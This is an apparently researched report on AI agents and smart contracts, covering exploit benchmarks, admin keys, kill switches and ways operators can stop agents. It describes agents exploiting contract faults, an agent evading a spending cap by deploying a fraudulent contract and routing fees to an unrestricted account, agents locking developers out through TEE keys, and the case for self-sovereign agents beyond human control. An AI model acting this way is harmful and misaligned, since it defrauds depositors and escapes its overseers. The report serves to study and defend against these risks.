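EVMbench, from OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec, tests how well agents can detect faults in smart contracts, patch them without breaking anything else, and exploit them on a private chain. Human auditors found the faults in 40 projects, mostly in public competitions. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) lists 117 faults, while most other reports give 120. The best scores were 45.6% for detecting, 41.5% for patching and 72% for exploiting, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*.

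The three scores cover different faults, so they may be less bad for defenders than they look. According to Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security*, the exploit score is based on only 24 faults and the patch score on 45. The agents' goals also differ. OpenAI explains that an agent told to steal the funds keeps trying until they are gone, whereas one told to find faults sometimes stops after the first.

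BountyBench, a 2025 benchmark led by researchers at Stanford, found the opposite for ordinary software. OpenAI's Codex agent with the model o3 patched 90% of the faults but exploited only 47.5%. A likely reason for the difference is that in BountyBench the agent is told which fault to patch, while in EVMbench it normally has to find the fault itself. When GPT-5.2 was told which mechanism was broken, it patched 90.2% of the faults in EVMbench. So repairing a fault seems to be fairly easy for these models once they know what is wrong, and finding it seems to be harder.

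### How far to trust the benchmarks

OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that sells audits and publishes widely used contract templates, reviewed part of EVMbench and found at least four faults that were labelled serious but could not be exploited. In one, the described attack relies on a number wrapping around when it falls below zero, but the contract's version of Solidity stops the transaction when this happens. An agent that correctly ignored such a fault would lose points. OpenZeppelin also warns that the best models had probably seen many of the audit reports in training.

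*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) addressed the second problem by using 22 real attacks that took place after all the tested models had been released. Claude Opus 4.6 detected 13 of the 20 faults on which it could be graded (65%), compared with 47.5% on EVMbench. Six of the 22 faults were so clear that nearly every agent found them, and four were missed by every agent. The difficult faults usually involved several contracts that relied on one another.

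Then five agents had up to six hours to exploit each of the 22 contracts, and all 110 attempts failed. This is hard to reconcile with SCONE-bench, where three models of a similar generation succeeded on more than half of the later cases. Differences in test conditions explain some of the gap. SCONE-bench counts the best of eight attempts, starts the agent with a million ether (or the equivalent currency on another chain) and supplies details such as token balances. Peng and colleagues made agents look up the state of the chain and obtain the necessary tokens themselves. Their 22 cases may also have been harder. One of the three researchers works at BlockSec, a security firm, and they conclude that human auditors are still necessary, but their test is closer than SCONE-bench to what a real attacker would face.

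The newest model in these fault-finding tests came out in February 2026. OpenAI reports that the EVMbench score for exploiting faults rose from 33.3% with GPT-5 to 71% with GPT-5.3-Codex in just over six months. In Help Net Security's *Open-source benchmark EVMbench tests how well AI agents handle smart contract exploits*, a partner at Paradigm says that the best models scored less than 20% when work on the benchmark began. The count of 110 failures from early 2026 may therefore not hold for models released since.

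### What tests, audits and proofs establish

A test establishes what a contract does with the inputs that somebody tried. A fuzzer tries many more inputs, but it can still miss a rare fault. If one input in a million triggers a fault and the fuzzer picks 10,000 inputs at random, the probability of missing it is:

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.99

Good fuzzers do better than this by steering towards code they have not yet reached. The fuzzer Delvecchio and colleagues used does this, but it tested one function at a time, so it could miss faults that appear only when several different functions are called in a particular order.

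Experienced auditors read the code and compare it with what the contract is supposed to do. Unlike a fuzzer, they can also question the specification. An audit covers only the version the auditors read. If an agent copies an audited exchange and changes the fee, the new contract is unaudited, even if the agent truthfully writes that the code comes from an audited project.

An agent can also review a contract, but its approval is weak evidence that the contract is safe. If a contract has three faults and a scan has an independent 47.5% chance of finding each one, the chance that it finds all three is about 11%. The wallet software Sequence, one of the projects in EVMbench, had two faults that all 26 combinations of model and agent software missed. Opus 4.6 marked the code containing one of them as secure. Allen and colleagues report that AI methods for analysing contracts have worked best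 in controlled settings with plenty of training data, and a contract newly invented by an agent meets neither condition.

If the same model writes and reviews the code, it may misunderstand the task the same way both times. Goel and colleagues used separate agents for writing, auditing and revising, all based on one model. In a trial with 300 contracts, when they switched off the step that sent faulty code back for revision, the share that compiled fell by 5.2 percentage points and the spread of the scores more than doubled. Review by the same model therefore improves the code, but as Do and colleagues argue, it can't replace an independent audit, because a model can overlook a fault and declare the code safe.

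Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a contract has a property for every possible input. For the copied exchange, one could try to prove that no trade reduces the product of the two balances. The attempt would have exposed Uranium's mistake without anyone thinking of the right test. Formal verification is the strongest of these methods, but it covers only the properties somebody wrote down. A proof about the product of the balances does not show that a lender can safely rely on the pool's price, or that the owner can't take the deposits. Such proofs also rely on assumptions about other contracts, for example that a token transfers the amount it reports.

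Delvecchio and colleagues point out that generated code doesn't come with a list of properties to check. An agent can write the list itself, but if it has misunderstood what the contract is for, it may well prove the wrong thing. The person who asked for the contract can check a one-line property more easily than several hundred lines of Solidity, so the list would be a good place for human review.

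### Whether deployers or attackers gain more

The deploying agent has an advantage over attackers before launch because it can scan the code first and fix any flaws before money is at stake. It also knows what the contract is meant to do, which an attacker has to infer. In the large test by Xiao and colleagues, scanning a contract with GPT-5 cost $1.22 on average. An agent that expects $1 million in deposits has good reason to run a hundred such scans, which would cost $122.

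After launch, the advantage shifts to the attacker, who needs to find only one serious fault that the deployer missed. Attackers can also try again with better models, so an immutable contract that an agent deploys after a clean scan has to withstand every model released while it still holds money.

So far, searching for faults at random has hardly been profitable. GPT-5's run over the 2,849 contracts cost $3,476, so the two faults it found would have earned an attacker about $109 each after costs. At a third of the cost, the same search would have made a total profit of about $2,500. Xiao and colleagues expect costs to fall sharply, since the amount of text a model must produce for a successful attack fell by 70% over four generations of Claude. Attackers can also save money by skipping contracts that hold little.

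Defenders can also run cheap scans, and keep running them after launch, but someone must be able to act on the results. Xiao and colleagues wrote to the developers of the contract with the faulty calculator and got no answer. A volunteer eventually moved the money to safety and returned it to its owners. The researchers found no way to contact the developer of the token-launching service, and four days after the agent discovered the service's fault, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

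An agent that launches a contract and then stops maintaining it leaves its users in the same position. The models available in 2026 can help a careful deployer remove many common faults, but the code they write isn't reliable enough to hold large deposits without independent review and someone to respond when a scan finds a new fault.

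## Who can change or stop a contract once it is deployed

People can respond to a newly discovered fault only if the contract's code allows it. Seneviratne (2024), in *The Feasibility of a Smart Contract "Kill Switch"*, compared nine blockchains and found that Ethereum has no general command for halting a contract from outside and leaves this to each contract's developers. The deployer, whether a person or an agent, therefore decides at launch who will have power over the contract later. Companies and network operators also have some power, but mostly over money or access rather than code.

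### Fixed code, adjustable settings and replaceable logic

Nobody has special powers over an immutable contract, so nobody can later raise its fee or take its deposits, but nobody can repair a fault either. Developers could once include a self-destruct function that erased the contract. Since an Ethereum upgrade in March 2024, this function still sends the contract's ether away but almost always leaves the code in place.

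A contract can also have fixed code that depends on a number someone is allowed to change. In Uniswap's second version, an account called the fee setter can switch on or off a setting that sends part of the trading fee to the protocol. Uniswap's token holders used this power to switch it on in December 2025. An agent that copies Uniswap's factory contract has to name a fee setter for the copy, and may well name its own account.

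An upgradeable contract usually consists of two contracts. The proxy has the address that users know, and it holds the deposits and the records. The logic contract contains the rules. Ebrahimi, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum*, describe how the two work together. On an exchange, a trade would go like this:

1. A trader calls the "swap" function at the proxy's address.
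2. The proxy has no such function, so it looks up the logic contract's address in its own storage.
3. The proxy runs the logic contract's code with an instruction named DELEGATECALL. The code reads and changes the proxy's records and pays out of the proxy's balance, as if it were the proxy's own code.
4. The proxy returns the result to the trader.

To upgrade the exchange, the admin deploys a new logic contract and changes the address stored in the proxy.

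When a system keeps its records in one contract and its code in another, called the logic contract, an agent upgrading the code can make mistakes that don't arise with a single contract. The records have numbered positions, and the new code has to use the same positions as the old. If the old code kept the fee in position 2 and the new code expects a balance there, it will treat the fee as a balance. In one common design, the logic contract also contains the upgrade function. If an agent leaves that function out of the new version, no one can upgrade the code again.

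Some proxies have a logic address that nobody can change. Developers use them to deploy copies of a contract cheaply, so a proxy alone does not prove that somebody can upgrade the contract.

### Who holds the admin key

If a single ordinary account is the admin, whoever has its private key can replace the logic within seconds. For an agent's contract, the key holder could be the agent, its operator or somebody who has broken into the agent's server. A contract can also lose its admin by accident. If the only copy of the key is in the protected memory of a machine that is permanently shut down, nobody can upgrade the contract any more.

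A multi-signature wallet divides this power among several keys. Suppose an upgrade needs four of seven keys, and thieves have a 5% chance of getting each key in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that thieves get at least four keys that year is about 0.02%. But keys often share a weakness. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) describes how attackers took about $50 million from the lender Radiant Capital in October 2024 by compromising the hardware wallets that held its signers' keys. One agent could also hold all seven keys, and this would not be visible on the ledger, which shows only addresses.

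With a time delay, the admin must announce an upgrade on the chain and wait, perhaps two days, before it takes effect. Depositors who dislike the new code can withdraw first. This protects them only if the admin can't block withdrawals during the wait, for example with a pause function that works immediately. The delay also holds up urgent repairs, so some projects let a small group, often called guardians, skip it.

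A token vote lets holders of a governance token decide whether to change or stop a contract. *Concentration in Governance Control Across Decentralised Finance Protocols* (2025) notes that DeFi projects typically start under one person or a small council and spread control later. If an agent launches the token and keeps most of the supply, it still controls the outcome. People can also buy or borrow votes. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed enough voting power to pass a proposal that emptied Beanstalk, a stablecoin project, causing losses of about $182 million.

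An admin can permanently renounce its key, usually by transferring the key's rights to an address for which nobody has a private key. In November 2025, the emergency signers of StakeWise, a service for earning rewards on ether, destroyed stolen tokens in a thief's wallet and reissued them to the project, recovering $20.7 million. StakeWise later held a vote on giving up such powers.

Renouncing one role may leave others in place. *Lessons Not Learned* (2026), a study of bridges, which move assets between blockchains, recommends looking for the weakest route to an upgrade. A reviewer checks the owner, the proxy's admin and the minimum delay, and looks for functions with names like "rescue" or "sweep" that let someone move deposits. *JANUS* (2024) automates a similar search by running a contract's functions from privileged and ordinary accounts and comparing the results.

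### Who controls the pool with the 0.05% fee

For the agent's copy of Uniswap, these choices work out as follows, assuming that the contract has no other special functions:

| Design | Who can change the fee | Who can pause trading | Who can take other people's deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immutable | nobody | nobody | nobody |
| Adjustable fee, at most 0.30% | the fee setter, up to 0.30% | nobody | nobody |
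| Adjustable fee, no maximum | the fee setter | the fee setter, in effect, with a fee near 100% | nobody |
| Upgradeable, one key | the key holder | the key holder | the key holder |
| Upgradeable, four of seven keys | any four signers | any four signers | any four signers |
| Upgradeable, one key and a two-day delay | the key holder, after two days | the key holder, after two days | the key holder, from anyone who has not left within two days |
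| Upgradeable, token vote | whoever has enough votes | whoever has enough votes | whoever has enough votes |
| Upgradeable, key renounced | nobody | nobody | nobody |

The admin of an upgradeable pool can add a function to take users' deposits, even if the original code has none. A promise that the fee will stay at 0.05% likewise depends on the admin keeping it.

The agent can't change an immutable pool, but it can at any time withdraw the initial 10 ETH and 20,000 tokens it supplied. If nobody else has made a deposit, trading then stops, although the contract still exists and works.

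### How many contracts have an admin

Most contracts on Ethereum are not upgradeable. Ebrahimi and colleagues examined all 50.8 million contracts deployed by September 2022 and found that 14.2% were proxies and 32.2% of those allowed upgrades, which is about 4.6% of all contracts. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) reports 3% in a set of 44 million.

Few admins use their power to upgrade a contract. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (2025) counts 830,387 upgradeable contracts on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain and finds that about 10% had ever changed their logic. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024) finds only 1.81% among 32,186 proxies on Ethereum. Part of the gap is probably due to how upgrades are counted, since many wallets share one logic contract and a single upgrade can add thousands of contracts to the first paper's count. *Characterizing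 Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications* (2024) found one contract that had been upgraded 92 times, and others where a new owner had taken over the right to upgrade.

Counting contracts gives a poor idea of how much money depends on admins, since factories have produced millions of contracts that hold little or nothing. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) checks which of the 500 contracts with the most ether have admin keys, because a future quantum computer might be able to work out the private keys. At least 70 of them, holding about 2.5 million ETH, had one. Contracts behind roughly $200 billion in stablecoins and other tokenised assets also had admin keys.

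The researchers identified admin keys from standard entries in each contract's log, such as a change of owner. This method misses contracts that use other names for the same powers. It may also include contracts whose owner has renounced control, because renouncing creates the same kind of entry.

### Freezing the money inside a contract

An immutable pool can still hold a token that somebody else controls. *The Hidden Plumbing of Stablecoins* (2026) notes that the issuer's contract has to process every on-chain transfer of a stablecoin, even those called "peer-to-peer". If the agent's pool held USDC and ether, and Circle blocked the pool's address, the USDC contract would reject every payment from the pool. Depositors couldn't withdraw their ether either, because a Uniswap withdrawal pays both assets in one transaction, which fails if either payment fails.

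Issuers often use this power. In January 2026 Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, USDT, froze $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (2026) identifies 2,418 blocked USDT addresses and 341 blocked USDC addresses. The 2,113 addresses relevant to its study of evasion held about $1.41 billion in USDT and $108 million in USDC just before they were frozen. Some of these were empty or nearly empty by then, although all had received stablecoins earlier, which suggests that their owners moved the money before the freeze.

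A freeze can also fail to stop money from moving. After the Balancer theft in November 2025, Sonic Labs, the company behind the Sonic blockchain, froze the suspected thief's addresses within two hours. According to Elem and Talmon, 78.5% of the funds were still lost because the thief had signed approvals that allowed transfers through a different address. No issuer can freeze ether itself, so a freeze cannot block the funds of a pyramid scheme that accepts only ether.

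### Websites, wallets and exchanges

Most people use a contract through a website or wallet app, and the company that runs it can hide the contract or display a warning. In July 2021 Uniswap Labs removed about a hundred tokens from Uniswap's main website, which it runs. The tokens and their pools stayed on the chain, and people could still trade them through other websites. Hiding a contract can protect inexperienced users from a scam, but it has little effect on agents, which can call the contract directly.

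Exchanges that check identities can refuse to cash out a scheme's proceeds. Marino and Juels note that companies offering custodial wallets, which hold their customers' keys, can also refuse to sign transactions. Allen and colleagues mention blacklists of funds linked to a crime, which help these companies recognise the money. Such refusals make a scheme less profitable but don't stop the contract. They work only if the proceeds eventually pass through a company that cooperates, and an agent that pays for its servers in cryptocurrency may not need such a company.

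### Network operators and validators

Second-layer networks are cheaper for agents to use, but many give a single company more control because it runs the sequencer, the computer that puts transactions in order. Coinbase does this for Base. In June 2024, after a theft from the exchange Velocore, the company behind the Linea network stopped producing blocks for about an hour and blocked the thief's addresses.

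Since January 2026, Linea's sequencer has also been able to reject some attacks before they happen. A contract's developers write a rule describing a state that should never occur, and the sequencer simulates each transaction and drops any that would break the rule. A rule that no trade may reduce the product of a pool's balances would have stopped the thefts from Uranium. But the developers have to supply the rule, and someone who launches a pyramid scheme has no reason to write one that would block it.

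On Arbitrum, another second-layer network, users can get around a sequencer's refusal by submitting the transaction through Ethereum and forcing it in after about a day. But the people who can upgrade the network's own contracts could change this rule.

An individual Ethereum validator has much less power. If 90% of validators refused to include a transaction, the rest would still include it in about one block in ten, and with a block every twelve seconds the average wait would be about two minutes. After the United States sanctioned the mixer Tornado Cash in 2022, many block producers left out its transactions, but others continued to include them. To exclude a transaction completely, a majority of validators would also have to reject other validators' blocks that contain it.

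On some chains, a smaller group can block a transaction. A transaction on Sui needs approval from validators with more than two thirds of the stake (the currency they put up as collateral), so a group with just over a third can block it. In May 2025 thieves took $220 million from the exchange Cetus, and Sui's validators froze $162 million of it by refusing transactions from two addresses. Validators with 90.9% of the stake then voted for an upgrade that recovered the frozen money.

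Elem and Talmon cite a scan by the exchange Bybit, which found that 16 of 166 blockchains could already freeze funds and another 19 could add this ability with small changes. VeChain disputes its place on the list, saying that no administrator can freeze funds alone and that its validators enforce a blocklist approved by a community vote in 2019. The owner of a blocklisted address still can't move the funds in it.

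### How Ethereum reversed the DAO theft

The most drastic way to control a contract from outside is to change the chain's own records. Ethereum's users did this in 2016 to return the money stolen from The DAO, an investment fund. The fund's code sent ether to an investor before reducing that investor's recorded balance. On 17 June an attacker exploited this with a contract that responded to each payment by requesting another while the record still showed the full balance. *USCSA* (2025) classifies the flaw as reentrancy.

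The fund's own rules kept the stolen ether in a separate contract for several weeks, which gave people time to debate a response. Miners, who then did the job validators do now, first considered refusing any transaction that would move the money. Researchers found that attackers could flood the miners with transactions that took a lot of computation to check but cost nothing to send, and developers dropped the plan.

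On 20 July most of the network switched to new software that moved about 12 million ether, including the stolen funds, to a contract whose only purpose was to refund investors. The software changed the balances once, in a way no ordinary transaction could have, and left the record of the theft on the ledger. Some users thought this betrayed the promise that code would run as written, and they kept running the old software. Their chain, Ethereum Classic, still exists, and the attacker kept the ether on that chain.

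Reversing a theft by changing a blockchain's software requires most users and companies to choose the same version. This would be harder on Ethereum now, partly because of stablecoins. If the chain split in two, each USDC token would exist on both sides, but Circle, which issues USDC, has only one dollar for each pair and would have to choose which token to redeem. Smaller chains still make such changes. Gnosis Chain changed its software in December 2025 to recover $9.4 million from the Balancer theft, a process that took about 30 days.

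Users will probably consider a reversal only for very large losses. Elem and Talmon found that, of the 601 cases where an emergency measure could have applied, fewer than 50 account for about 80% of the losses. If agents launched a thousand fraudulent contracts, the loss from each would probably be too small to justify changing the chain, even if the total matched that of one famous theft.

### What happened to Forsage

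Marino and Juels's example of an agent that launches a pyramid scheme closely resembles Forsage, which people launched on Ethereum in early 2020. Participants paid ether to join and earned money by recruiting others. At its peak, Forsage was one of the most heavily used contracts on Ethereum. Researchers including Juels later found that around 88% of its users had lost money.

The Philippines' securities regulator ordered Forsage to stop in September 2020, and Montana's did the same in March 2021, but the promoters carried on. In August 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged eleven founders and promoters, saying that the scheme had raised more than $300 million. A grand jury in Oregon indicted the four founders, all Russians, in February 2023.

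These measures affected only people, and no authority could delete the Ethereum contract, which remains at its address. But the contract can only pass on new money, so it does little harm once nobody is recruiting. Its use had fallen far below the 2020 peak before the American charges, as Ethereum fees rose and the promoters moved to other chains.

Forsage only partly supports the fear of unstoppable fraud. The contract kept running despite every legal order, but it depended on promoters whom the authorities could eventually identify by their names, videos and social media accounts. An agent could write the advertisements itself and post them from many accounts, which would leave investigators without such visible people to pursue.

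### Kill switches for contracts that agents deploy

Marino and Juels want researchers to explore giving contracts that agents deploy a kill switch, a built-in function for stopping the contract. In the basic design, the contract stores a value indicating whether it is paused, and each sensitive function checks this value first. A well-designed switch for the agent's exchange would stop trades and new deposits but still allow withdrawals. In a pyramid scheme, it could stop new payments but couldn't return money that the contract had already passed on.

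Deciding who should hold a contract's off switch is hard. If the agent holds it, the switch is useless when the agent is the problem, and anyone who takes over the agent can use it. The operator may be dishonest or have stopped paying attention. An AI company or wallet provider could hold it, but would have to monitor thousands of contracts and decide which are harmful. A court would be slow and might not know that the contract exists.

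Across 52 incidents, Elem and Talmon found that fixed groups of key holders typically stopped the damage in about 30 minutes, appointed councils took 60 to 90 minutes, and votes took days or weeks. Councils contained the damage more successfully on average, 54.4% against 38.0% for the key holders, but there were only nine council cases, and those may have been easier. An emergency stop doesn't help if the attacker takes everything in one transaction.

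Their model weighs a quick response against the cost of giving somebody this power. For a single type of attack, it comes to:

expected cost = cost of distrust + probability of attack × (response time × rate of loss + disruption)

Suppose a pool has a 2% chance per year of an attack that drains $100,000 an hour. The expected loss is $1,000 a year if a key holder responds in 30 minutes, and $2,500 if a council responds in 75 minutes. If both cause the same disruption, the council is the better choice only if users value being able to trust it more at over $1,500 a year. Elem and Talmon caution that nobody can measure the cost of distrust reliably.

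Users have reason to distrust a contract with a kill switch, because whoever holds the switch can freeze their money by mistake, under pressure or in a dispute. The crypto company World Liberty Financial, for example, blacklisted $107 million of its tokens belonging to Justin Sun, one of its largest investors. Thieves may also try to steal the key to the switch. Seneviratne suggests using separate keys for pausing and restarting a contract, and replacing them after each use.

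Designers can also limit what an emergency switch does or how long it works. The emergency council of the exchange Curve can stop certain token payments but can't freeze deposits or withdrawals. Balancer gave some of its pools a pause function that expired after a fixed period, so that the pools would eventually become immutable. When a thief attacked Balancer in November 2025, the team could pause the newer pools, but the function had expired in the older ones, and the thief emptied them.

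A deployer can also leave the switch out. The protocol accepts contracts without one, and an agent that copies a contract can delete the code that checks the switch. A company that offers deployment tools could refuse to launch contracts without a switch, but an agent can write its own tools and sign with its own key. Ethereum also can't distinguish an agent's deployment from a person's, so it couldn't enforce a rule that applied only to agents.

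The remaining option is for users to avoid contracts that have no off switch. This might work for an exchange whose depositors worry about bugs, but fraudsters can present the lack of a switch as an advantage. Forsage's promoters told recruits that they could trust the scheme because nobody could change or stop its contract.

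## Who can stop the agent behind a contract

Stopping an agent prevents it from deploying more contracts, advertising the old ones or misusing an admin key, but the contracts it has already deployed keep running. If the agent holds the only admin key to a faulty contract, stopping the agent also means that no one can pause the contract. An operator who wants to be able to stop the agent and still pause the contract needs their own admin role in the contract.

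### What an agent needs to keep acting

An agent needs a signing key, a model, a computer to run on and money to pay for them. Taking away any one of these stops the agent, unless it can find a replacement.

Most agents rent their model, sending each step of their work to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic and paying for the answer. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) calls this dependence a kill switch, because the company can halt the agent at once by banning its account or withdrawing the model. An agent may be able to get around a ban by switching to another company. Qu and colleagues mention OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one service and accepts cryptocurrency.

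Other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can download Llama, DeepSeek or Qwen, and nobody can recall the copies. People can also retrain them, and Hu and colleagues cite research in which a few hours of further training removed an open model's safeguards entirely. The developer of such a model cannot stop an agent that uses it, but the owner of the computer running the model can.

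An agent that rents its model can run on a small server, while one with its own copy of a large model needs expensive graphics cards. A cloud company can shut down either machine. Some agents may instead use decentralised networks, which rent out computers belonging to many owners. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design paper about agents that outlive their owners, says that anyone can buy computing power there without an account or permission from a company or government. Allen and colleagues think that small jobs, such as running a model, are likely to be cheaper on these networks than with a large cloud company, though they say good comparisons are lacking. Each owner can still switch off their machine, so the agent must be able to move to another.

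The ways to cut off an agent's money are much the same whether its model is rented or downloaded. The operator can stop refilling the wallet, and a stablecoin issuer can freeze its tokens, but nobody can freeze ether. An agent with savings can also keep running long after its income stops. Qu and colleagues cite a reported cost of about a dollar an hour to run MiniMax M2.5, a recent model. At that rate, the $114,000 in the original Spore.fun agent's wallet would last 13 years. Strangers can also top up an agent's wallet, as they did for Lobstar Wilde.

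### Ways of holding the key

An operator who controls the key can cut off the agent's money without finding its server or persuading a model company to act. How easily they can do this depends on the wallet.

In a hosted wallet, a company keeps the key and signs the transactions the agent submits. The operator can close the account, and the company can refuse to sign, on its own initiative or under a court order.

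A smart account is a wallet that is itself a contract. Under ERC-4337, a standard for such wallets on Ethereum, the agent signs a request instead of an ordinary transaction. A service called a bundler puts the request into a transaction, and the wallet's code checks the request against the owner's rules before carrying it out. According to *AI agents*, these rules can include spending limits, lists of permitted addresses and session keys. A session key is a temporary key with narrow powers, which might work for only one week and only for trades on one exchange. The owner gives the agent a session key and keeps the main key, which can cancel the session key.

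EIP-7702, part of an Ethereum upgrade in May 2025, lets an ordinary account use a contract's code in a similar way. But the account's original private key still has full control, so anyone who has it can ignore the limits or replace the code. The limits therefore restrain the agent only if it has a session key and no access to the original key.

TON, a blockchain with close links to the messaging app Telegram, has a wallet with separate keys for the owner and the agent. As TON's *Agentic wallet contracts* explains, the agent generates its own key pair and gives the user the public key. The user then deploys the wallet from their own account, which the contract records as the owner. The agent can sign transactions, while the owner can withdraw the money, replace the agent's key or cut the agent off by setting the key to zero. The agent can still spend the wallet's whole balance before the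 owner reacts, and TON advises users to deposit only what they can afford to lose. The contracts are a preview and have not been audited.

The operator can use a multi-signature wallet to require a human signature for every payment. If the agent has one key, a person has another, and the wallet needs both, the person can stop the agent by not signing. This fails if the agent has enough keys to act alone, or if the person approves everything without reading it. It is also impractical for an agent that makes hundreds of small payments a day. Some smart accounts can require a human signature only for payments above a certain amount.

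The last option is to keep the key inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), as Spore.fun's agents did. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), another speculative design paper, explains that the agent can generate the key there, so that nobody, not even the person who deployed the agent, can extract the key or sign in the agent's place. An agent called tee_hee_he demonstrated this by locking even its developers out of its accounts for a set period. The machine's owner can still switch the machine off, but the key and the money may then be lost.

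| Type of wallet | Who can stop the agent from spending | What the operator has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted wallet | the wallet company, or the operator through the company | the company's honesty and security |
| Smart account with a session key | the owner | the wallet's code and the safety of the main key |
| TON's split wallet | the owner, if quick enough | unaudited code and the safety of the owner's key |
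| Multi-signature wallet | the human signer | the signer's attention, and that they keep their key safe |
| Key in a TEE | whoever runs the machine, or anyone to whom the agent's code gives a kill switch | the chip's maker, the hardware and the agent's code |

Allen and colleagues point out that a TEE's users have to trust that the manufacturer built the chip as promised and didn't keep a copy of its secret key. Attackers may also find a way into the hardware.

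None of these wallets prevents the agent from opening another account, which is free. If the agent can send money to an address of its choice, it can fund a new account that has no owner and no limits, and revoking its key to the first wallet will not affect that account.

### Caps, permitted contracts and circuit breakers

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* argues for "bounded autonomy", letting agents do as much as people can safely delegate, but no more. Allen and colleagues think agents on blockchains particularly need such bounds, because nobody can suspend a misbehaving agent or reverse its payments the way a platform operator can.

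A spending cap limits how much the agent can pay out in a given period. Without a cap, a faulty agent can lose all of a $3,000 wallet in one transaction, but with a cap of $100 a day it would need 30 days. If the cap resets at midnight, the agent can spend $100 just before and another $100 just after, so the owner could lose $200 within minutes.

The cap also has to cover every asset in the wallet. Lobstar Wilde gave away memecoins, so a limit on payments in Solana's currency would not have stopped the transfer. The wallet's code needs a price from an oracle to apply a dollar limit to such tokens, and the price of a thinly traded token is easy to manipulate.

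A rate limit restricts the number of transactions rather than their value. It helps when an agent gets stuck in a loop and repeats a small payment hundreds of times.

The owner can also restrict the agent to a list of permitted contracts. An agent that can call only one exchange can't send its money directly to a fraudster, but it may be able to buy a worthless token the fraudster is selling there. If the exchange is upgradeable, its admin can replace the logic while the address stays on the list.

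These limits all apply before a payment goes through. A circuit breaker instead suspends the agent's permissions automatically if the agent suddenly spends much faster than usual or departs from its declared behaviour. If an agent normally spends $5 an hour, a breaker might trip at $20 an hour. A lower threshold catches more problems but also interrupts more legitimate work, and an attacker who knows the threshold can stay just below it. Somebody also has to decide when the agent may start again.

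As a further safeguard, *AI agents* suggests that the wallet carry out a risky action only after receiving a mathematical proof that a particular model produced the decision. This would stop a thief who bypasses the model. It might not have helped AIxbt, whose attacker gave the agent instructions through the control panel. The right model could have processed those instructions, and the proof would then have been valid.

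### What a $100 cap does not cover

Suppose an agent with a daily spending cap of $100 deploys a 10,000-byte contract. Deployment costs about $6 if gas is cheap. The contract promises high returns, and 500 people each deposit $200. They have put $100,000 at risk, a thousand times the agent's daily cap, but the agent's wallet has recorded only $6 of spending. The deposits go from the users' accounts to the contract, so they don't count towards the cap or trip a circuit breaker that monitors the agent's spending.

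A spending cap of $100 a day on the agent's wallet limits how many contracts it can deploy, but at $6 each it could still deploy 16 a day. If a contract takes a 5% fee on $100,000 of deposits and sends it to a new account that the agent controls, the agent also has $5,000 that no cap applies to, as much as its wallet could spend in 50 days.

A better safeguard would be for the owner to let the agent make small payments on its own but require a human signature for any new contract. In a smart account, the rules would have to block both direct deployment and calls to factory contracts that deploy on the agent's behalf. They would also have to block payments to unknown addresses, because otherwise the agent could send $6 to an unrestricted account and deploy from there.

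An owner who notices the scheme the next day can revoke the agent's key, but this does not return the depositors' money.

### An agent whose rules nobody can change

Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, built an agent that shows how far fixed rules can protect agents from being stopped. The agent is a neural network with 416 weights, not a language model, and it runs on a test version of Solana. Software calculates the weights from the agent's private key. At each step, a program called the prover supplies a mathematical proof that the network still has the right weights, and the contract rejects the step if the proof fails. On 2 August 2026, Suzuki permanently gave up the power to change the contracts' rules.

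The agent is still easy to stop. To take another step, it needs a working blockchain, money in its account, a new proof, and an oracle's signature on its input data. The operator runs the prover, holds the oracle's key and pays the network's fees, and can halt the agent by ceasing to do any of these. Anyone who copies the private key can also take over the agent completely, and the design has no way to move it to a new key. Suzuki suggests removing the single operator's power by spreading the key and the proving work over several independent machines, but has not built this.

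Spore.fun used trusted execution environments (TEEs) to protect its agents' keys from outsiders, but its developers could still stop the agents with a kill switch. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* cites Spore.fun as evidence that agents already operate "with no human able to reach in and stop them," but the kill switch means that Spore.fun doesn't support this claim.

### The case for self-sovereign agents

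Qu and colleagues argue that self-sovereign agents are possible in the near term, though they don't recommend building them. They say the parts already exist separately: wallets that need no bank, servers that a program can rent, agents that earn some money, and software that tests and installs its own updates. In their view, someone only has to combine these parts and make the result reliable.

Developers may have a financial reason to build an agent they can't control. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent's income is at risk whenever a platform can suspend its account, restrict its requests or change the rules. An agent that depends less on any one platform could earn more steadily.

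How the developer gets paid also affects who can stop the agent. If an agent and its copies all use one wallet that the developer shares, the developer can hold them back by withdrawing the money. Each copy could instead have a private wallet and pass part of its surplus to the developer. Or the copies could keep everything, leaving the developer with neither income nor control. Qu and colleagues expect the first two arrangements to appear earlier because they pay the developer. If they are right, some early agents will still have a human who can cut off their funds.

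One answer to the objection that agents can't earn enough is that an agent needs to be profitable only in some narrow field, and perhaps only some of the time. For example, one agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, according to its builder. Running an agent all week at a dollar an hour would cost $168, leaving $32 for other expenses. The example shows that an agent can make some money, but one good week is little evidence that it could cover its expenses for a year.

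Qu and colleagues argue that companies and governments can use central control to make such agents rarer but cannot rule them out, since an agent can spread its work over several providers and countries. This is probably true, but making them rarer would still prevent a good deal of harm. Qu and colleagues warn that even a few could matter, as early computer viruses did.

### What still holds these agents back

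The April 2026 version of *Self-Sovereign Agent* is fairly pessimistic about agents earning money. It cites the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, in which the agent Manus completed only 2.5% of the work to an acceptable standard. It also notes that an agent might finish a job and still lose money on it, and that no good benchmark measures income and costs together.

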